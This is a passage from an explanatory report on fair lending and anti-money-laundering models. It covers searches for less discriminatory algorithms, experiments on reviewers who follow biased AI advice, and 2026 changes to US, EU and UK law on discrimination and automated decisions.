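Another approach uses group data only to compare finished models. The lender trains many models, discards those that aren't accurate enough, and chooses the remaining model with the smallest gap between groups. The chosen model applies one rule to everyone and never receives the applicant's group.

Under US disparate impact law, a lender can defend a gap in approvals by showing that its model serves a business need, but it can still lose if another model would meet that need with a smaller gap. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that one exists in nearly all cases and that firms should therefore make a reasonable effort to look for it.

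The search can work because models with similar accuracy often make different mistakes. If two applicants both have about a 75% chance of repaying, a small change in the training data can decide which of them gets the loan. Over thousands of such close decisions, one model may approve noticeably more minority applicants than another model does.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about 4 million models on public data about incomes, jobs and New York mortgages. Among models of the same type trained on the same data, the gap in selection rates between white people and others often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. Their method estimates an upper limit on how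 much another model is likely to reduce the gap. A lender can use this estimate as evidence in court that it has searched enough for a less discriminatory model.

The models were small and took very little compute to train. Hays and colleagues expect less variation with the much larger datasets lenders use, so a search might achieve less there. They also suggest using the method to choose among many prompts for an LLM, which would suit a bank that rents its model.

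In practice, most of the lenders interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* relied mainly on removing one input at a time and retraining. A few built thousands of candidate models and accepted a 1% to 2% loss in performance for a smaller gap between groups. Others accepted no loss, which some interviewees found inconsistent because a firm may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it.

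### Whether the improvement carries over to new data

When a lender tests many models and chooses the one with the smallest measured gap, the improvement looks larger than it is. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 5 percentage points, and each measurement of the gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest of the 100 measurements will be about 2.5 points on average. The lender would seem to have halved the gap, but it would still be 5 points for new applicants.

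Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, chose the best of 100 models on one set of people and tested it on another. On a large income dataset, the gap in selection rates between groups still fell among the second set by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model and the search. Performance improved for one type of model and fell for another. On a German credit dataset of only 1,000 people, the gap did not fall significantly.

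A lender can also search in good faith and reject the model that would have been fairest. In the income data, the search picked the model with the smallest gap on new people 30% to 73% of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue against penalising firms merely because they considered and rejected such a model.

Gillis and colleagues replaced random retraining with an optimisation program that looks for the linear model with the smallest gap between groups in how often people are wrongly refused. The alternative had to make no more errors of either kind than the existing model, or only slightly more when the existing model was of a more complex type. They found an alternative in all 18 audits, and in 15 its gap was still smaller than the existing model's on new data.

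The limits on errors held up less well. In 15 of the 18 audits, the alternative accepted a larger share of bad risks on new data than the existing model did. On the German data, one alternative reduced the gap from 6.9 to 4.7 points but accepted 62.3% of bad risks, up from 34.4%. It also refused far fewer good borrowers, so it was mostly a more lenient model. Results were much better on a larger set of credit files, where one alternative cut the gap from 10.2 to 2.3 points while the share of bad risks accepted rose only from 11.6% to 12.6%. Those files didn't include a protected characteristic, so the groups compared were people with short and long credit records.

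Uncertainty about performance also caused a dispute at Upstart. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored Upstart's lending model on behalf of two civil rights and consumer groups. It found that the approval rate was lower for Black applicants. It also identified an alternative model that it thought would probably have reduced the gap and still met Upstart's needs. Upstart updated its model before the firm finished its analysis, so the firm recommended running the same search for alternatives on later versions.

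Upstart objected that the proposed alternative would make its lending decisions too inaccurate. It proposed a different alternative, but the monitor, Relman Colfax, did not validate Upstart's claims about it, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center. Relman Colfax wanted the comparison to allow for uncertainty about how any model will perform. The two sides never agreed on a method.

The monitor has the better argument on this point. Suppose one model correctly predicts the outcomes of 85.0% of 5,000 loans and a fairer model correctly predicts 84.6%. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it is a weak reason to reject the fairer model. But the lender still needs a limit, set in advance, on how much accuracy it will give up, because a series of small losses can add up to a large one.

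### When fairness costs accuracy

Equalizing approval rates makes a very accurate model less accurate if the groups really differ in how often they repay. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants in one group would repay, and 800 of 1,000 in another. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, leaving a gap of 10 percentage points. Closing the gap would mean refusing 100 applicants in the first group who would repay or approving 100 in the second who wouldn't. Either change would lower the accuracy of the decisions from 100% to 95%.

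If a model is only 90% accurate, another model could in principle be just as accurate and have no gap between groups. Laufer and colleagues proved a general version of this result, and found that on real data the trade-off between accuracy and closing the gap was unavoidable only at extremely high accuracy. They also note that the fairer model may be impossible to find in practice, since building it could require knowing who will repay. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when a model falls short of the best possible trade-off, a single replacement can reduce errors for both groups without widening the gap and without using anyone's group membership.

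Accuracy also doesn't fully measure what a lender loses. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) measures the cost of a fairness penalty by the expected loss on the loans a model approves. For each loan, this is the probability of default times the amount owed times the share the lender would not recover. A $10,000 loan with a 5% chance of default and a 60% loss if the borrower defaults has an expected loss of $300. Two models with the same accuracy can have very different total expected losses if one makes its mistakes on larger loans.

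In money-laundering work, a fairer model can seem less accurate because the labels used to test it reflect past investigators' biases, which a less fair model repeats. The bank should compare the models on a random sample of newly investigated customers before deciding that the fairer one is worse.

Better data can improve both fairness and accuracy. Suppose 1,000 applicants have short credit records, and the lender knows only that 70% of people like them repay. It requires a 75% chance of repayment, so it refuses them all, including 700 who would have repaid. If their bank statements separate them into 500 people with a 90% chance of repaying and 500 with a 50% chance, the lender approves the first group, of whom 450 repay and 50 default. It refuses the second group, of whom 250 would have repaid. Its mistakes fall from 700 to 300, and if short records are more common in a minority group,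 the gap in approval rates between groups narrows too.

In *Modernizing Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) argue that a model's lower accuracy for some groups is a harm in itself, and that the law's focus on equal approvals and interest rates has discouraged lenders from using new kinds of data. The benefit of new data depends on the model reading it equally well for everyone. If an LLM misreads payments from people with foreign names, as in MortarBench, the extra data could widen the accuracy gap between groups.

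## Human review and legal duties

Firms often respond to concerns about a biased model by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Several laws rely on the same safeguard. Human review works only if reviewers recognise the model's mistakes and don't add their own.

### Experiments on reviewers

The clearest numbers come from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people recruited online in the United States to choose candidates for interview. Each scenario had a job description and five CVs: two from white men, two from equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one from a plainly unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to take two from one group and one from the other.

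Participants first chose without help, then with recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers controlled how often the AI favoured white candidates, and took the moderate levels of bias from tests of three real language models. The table shows how often participants chose two white candidates and one other candidate.

| Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | White majority chosen, high-paid jobs | White majority chosen, low-paid jobs |
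|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| 0% | 9% | 14% |
| About 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 50% | 49% | 54% |
| About 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 100% | 90% | 85% |

With moderately biased advice, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. They resisted only the most extreme advice, and only slightly. Even those who rated the advice as poor followed it. When the advice favoured only non-white candidates for high-paid jobs, their chance of choosing a white majority fell by about 45 percentage points.

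The candidates were equally good, however, so following the AI did not mean choosing a worse one and was a reasonable way to break a tie. The experiment shows that people fail to correct bias in close cases, but it does not show that they would accept a clearly wrong recommendation. That is still a problem for a bank, because many cases near its threshold are close.

Professionals may be harder to sway. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. The 705 bankers chose one loan applicant from each pair they saw. The applicants were real people who had earlier received some money, which was then tripled, and decided how much to give back. Each banker's pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had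 returned.

Some participants decided alone, while others saw grades from one of two models, neither of them an LLM. The "generic" model used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" model used neither attribute. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants followed the generic model no less than the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic model favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants followed both models only loosely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A model can therefore reverse the direction of a group's bias even when its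 members often choose against the model's grades.

In later interviews, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

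Human review can reduce bias. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters' choices from a list of AI recommendations scored 0.791 on a measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer, compared with at most 0.699 for the recommendations alone. The recruiters' choices scored even higher when they searched for more candidates after seeing the list. An analyst with a queue of alerts and a few minutes for each rarely has time for that kind of extra search.

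Overrides can also introduce bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, cites a study in which race helped predict when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice, with longer sentences for Black offenders. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes how the same thing could happen in lending. A model rates an applicant as low-risk but marks the prediction as uncertain, which makes the loan officer suspicious enough to refuse the loan. If officers do this more often to minority applicants, warnings meant to protect those applicants lead to more of them being refused.

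People do not necessarily step in where they are most needed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

Specific warnings about bias may work better than general ones. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared parole decisions that people made alone, with an AI, and with an AI plus a visual explanation of its bias, and found that the explanations made decisions fairer. A bank could similarly tell analysts, for example, that its model wrongly escalates a certain kind of case twice as often for one group.

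### What is known about compliance analysts

No published experiment appears to have tested whether compliance analysts correct a biased model. In the closest one, *AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Bagashvili, 2025), 52 anti-money-laundering staff at a bank in Georgia did tasks such as researching a company's owners and assessing a new customer's risk, with or without an LLM. Bagashvili measured speed, accuracy, satisfaction and confidence, but not whether the LLM changed how staff treated different groups of customers.

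Analysts may be reluctant to challenge a model's advice. *Rethinking Experts' Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment* reports a survey of 1,497 specialists and interviews with nine. They often relied heavily on their organisation's risk framework, sometimes at the expense of their own judgment, and fear of repercussions for independent judgment influenced their assessments. An analyst takes a personal risk by clearing an alert against the model's advice, but not by escalating it.

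*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) proposes a system in which the model reduces investigators' workload but investigators remain accountable for the outcome. A bank can test whether its investigators use their own judgment. It could randomly label a sample of borderline alerts "escalate" or "clear" before investigators review them, and have a second team decide the same cases without seeing the labels. If investigators escalate 60% of the alerts labeled "escalate" and 30% of those labeled "clear", the label is changing about three decisions in ten.

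### The cases nobody reviews

Even perfect reviewers can't correct a case they never see. Suppose an LLM reads 1,000 alerts, 50 of which are true cases.

| | Escalated | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 200 | 800 |
| True cases | 40 | 10 |
| Innocent customers | 160 | 790 |

If investigators review only the escalated alerts and make no mistakes, they clear all 160 innocent customers and keep the 40 true cases. They never see the other 10 true cases, which were not escalated. Perhaps eight of those involve payment references in a language the model reads badly, but the investigators could not tell this from their files.

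During a month of live use of the money-mule system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, the share of alerts that proved useful rose from 61% to over 89%, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302. This was an improvement for the three analysts who handled the alerts. But both figures cover only accounts that the system flagged, so they don't measure how many mules it missed or whose accounts those mules used.

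If an underwriter reviews only the loan applications that a model approves, she can stop a bad loan, but she never sees the good borrowers the model mistakenly rejected.

The remedy is to review some of the cleared alerts too, as Huyut advises for sanctions alerts. In the example, a random sample of 80 cleared alerts would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 10 true cases. One month's sample could easily include none, so the bank should combine results over many months before comparing groups.

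### US lending law after April 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating by race, religion, national origin, sex, age and several other traits. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, also recognised disparate-impact claims under what it called the "effects test".

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22 and effective July 21. Regulation B now states that the act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A neutral criterion can still be unlawful if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

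The bureau bases its reasoning on the wording of the act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) quotes the bureau's view that ECOA doesn't mention disparate impact and lacks the language about effects found in other anti-discrimination laws. The act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" a trait, and the bureau reads that phrase as not referring to the effects of an action, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). In the bureau's view, the effects test came from legislative history, not the act itself.

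In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the rule, replies that Congress modelled ECOA on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted disparate-impact claims. Regulators of both parties then applied the disparate-impact test for decades, and Congress amended the act several times without rejecting it.

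The critics' argument from history is stronger than their argument from the text. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on the Act's ban on making housing "otherwise" unavailable, a phrase that refers to a result. Employment law has a similar phrase, but ECOA doesn't. The Court also gave weight to the fact that Congress had left an established interpretation in place, which helps the critics. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so they can reject the bureau's view.

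Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Two housing and community groups and two companies that test lending models for discrimination sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect, and both sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The publication expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well agree with the bureau. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

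### What US lenders still have to do

Disparate-impact claims are still available under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. In January 2026 the US housing department proposed repealing its regulation on such claims, but the Supreme Court has interpreted the act itself to allow them. Many states also have their own laws. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong ones, and notes that New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may still be unlawful there. For these reasons, Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis.

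A lender's model might deduct points for regular money transfers abroad, which would burden migrants. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new rule, a car-loan applicant could not bring a disparate-impact claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act unless a court rejects the bureau's reading of the Act, though state law may allow such a claim. A mortgage applicant could still sue under the Fair Housing Act.

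An LLM whose output changes with an applicant's name is harder to classify. The name affects the outcome, as in direct discrimination, but the lender may not have intended that. It is unclear how courts will treat such a case. If a lender runs a paired test, finds a penalty for Black names and keeps using the model, it would probably have more difficulty denying intent. This gives lenders a perverse incentive not to test, although ignorance would not protect them from a disparate-impact claim over a mortgage.

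Lenders that use a model must still give specific reasons for refusing credit. They can therefore face legal trouble if the reason in the model's output is "other" or a credit history that is not in the file, even if approval rates are equal across groups.

**Model risk.** In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaces their main guidance on managing models, from 2011, and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

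The new guidance covers conventional credit models, including one that uses income figures extracted by an LLM, but it excludes generative and agentic AI, such as an LLM that writes a recommendation. A bank could therefore validate its credit model carefully without testing the LLM that extracts the figures, even if that LLM is the source of the bias. The guidance still calls for banks to choose suitable controls for tools outside its scope, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of generative AI.

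The guidance is a weak tool against bias, even for the models it covers. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", sets no enforceable standards, and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks can still use its advice on testing suppliers' products and monitoring results to check for differences between groups.

### The EU's AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud.

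| Task | Position under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Sanctions screening, adverse media and money-laundering alerts at a bank | Not listed |
| Loan files | High-risk if the system evaluates a person's creditworthiness |
| Insurance | High-risk for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance; claims handling not listed |
| Staff messages | High-risk if the system monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour |

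A listed system can avoid being classed as high-risk if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. An LLM that turns an applicant's scanned payslip into text might qualify, but one that judges whether the applicant's income is reliable probably wouldn't.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias that could lead to discrimination. They must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. Lenders must assign competent people to oversee a credit scoring system and must assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027.

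*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) identifies a difficulty with the oversight duty. A regulator has to know what the right decision was to judge whether a reviewer relied too much on the system. In a dispute about fairness, a supplier and a bank may reasonably disagree about the right decision, and it is unclear whether the bank's reviewers must follow the supplier's definition of fairness.

### Automated decisions in money-laundering work

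Anti-money-laundering systems fall under a different EU law. Article 76(5) of Regulation 2024/1624, which applies from July 10, 2027, lets banks and other covered firms use automated processes or AI to make decisions if three conditions are met.

- The system may use only data that the firm obtained through its customer checks under the regulation.
- A person must meaningfully intervene in any decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.
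- The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity to the authorities.

The EU rule does not require a person to be involved in clearing an alert, unless the clearance leads to lighter checks on the customer. It therefore gives more protection to someone whose account a bank wants to close than to the public when a model wrongly clears an alert.

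The regulation doesn't define "meaningful", but a review is unlikely to count if the reviewer approves every recommendation in ten seconds. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to general data protection law in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank should therefore keep evidence that its reviewers have the time and authority to disagree, and that they sometimes do.

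### UK equality law

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Equality Act 2010 matters more. Its definition of race includes colour, nationality, and ethnic and national origins. Direct race discrimination in providing a service is generally unlawful whatever the firm's motive, and a firm can't justify it on grounds of cost or accuracy. A firm can justify indirect discrimination if the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

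For example, a rule that raises a customer's risk score for regular cash deposits might burden one ethnic group more than others. Preventing money laundering is a legitimate aim, but the bank would have to show that the rule helps find launderers and that a less harmful rule would not do as well. Error rates by group are useful evidence on both points.

### Sensitive data and separate thresholds

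To measure bias, a firm may need data that privacy law restricts. EU law gives special protection to data such as ethnic origin, religion and health, which can include an estimate of someone's ethnicity from a surname, as in BISG. Nationality, age and sex do not have this special protection, so firms can test for bias on those grounds more easily.

The original AI Act let suppliers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias if they showed that other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. They also had to restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards. The 2026 amendments extend this permission to firms that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk, where the processing is strictly necessary and the safeguards are in place. This matters most for models that detect money laundering, because banks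 run these models themselves and they are not on the high-risk list.

UK law permits firms to use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, but not to make decisions about particular people. In the United States, Regulation B generally bars creditors from asking about race in non-mortgage lending, but it makes an exception for voluntary self-tests.

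A law that lets firms test models with group data does not necessarily let them set a different threshold for each group. In the UK, a higher alert threshold for one ethnic group would be direct discrimination against everyone else, even if the bank only wanted to equalise false alarms. EU law also prohibits direct racial discrimination in services, and since December 2012 it has barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums. Regulation B bars lenders from considering race or sex in credit decisions.

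US law allows some lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, but the April rule stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. In all these places, searching for a less discriminatory model carries less legal risk than using separate thresholds.

### Country risk and national origin

Anti-money-laundering rules require firms to consider country risk. The EU regulation lists geographical risk factors and requires stricter checks on business involving high-risk countries, and UK rules are similar. But equality laws restrict treating people worse because of their national or ethnic origin. A bank must therefore take country into account without giving it so much weight that it breaks those laws.

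A bank can avoid much of the conflict by considering where a customer sends money separately from where the customer comes from. Samira Haddad, the caterer, was born in Beirut, lives in Birmingham and sends money to Lebanon. Even if Lebanon is on the UK's list of high-risk countries, her birthplace doesn't trigger the compulsory stricter checks. Under the UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017, a person is "established" in such a country by living there, not merely by having been born there. Her transfers are relevant evidence, but so are their size, their regularity and the fact that they go to her parents.

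An exception in the Equality Act also covers part of the conflict by allowing a firm to treat people differently because of nationality or place of residence when legislation requires it. The exception doesn't extend to ethnic origin, so it would not excuse a model that gives every customer with an Arabic name a higher risk score.

Similarly, under the official commentary on Regulation B, a US lender may not refuse credit because an applicant comes from a particular country, but it may consider the applicant's immigration status and any law that restricts dealings with that country's citizens.

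The EU's main directive on race discrimination does not cover different treatment based on nationality. A separate directive on payment accounts prohibits banks from discriminating by nationality or residence against people who live legally in the EU and want an account. A bank must still refuse an account if opening it would break anti-money-laundering law, but it needs a reason that applies to that customer.

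It is hard to keep a customer's birthplace, name and payment destination separate when an LLM reads them together. The LLM may also count a country twice. Suppose a written rule adds 10 points for a customer's transfers to Lebanon, and the LLM adds another 4 because her file mentions Beirut. The bank can justify the 10 points by pointing to the rule, but it has no rule to cite for the other 4. It is safer to calculate country risk from residence and payments with ordinary code, and to remove birthplace and nationality from the text the LLM reads unless the task needs them. The bank can then test pairs of files that differ only in birthplace and treat any difference in score as a warning sign.
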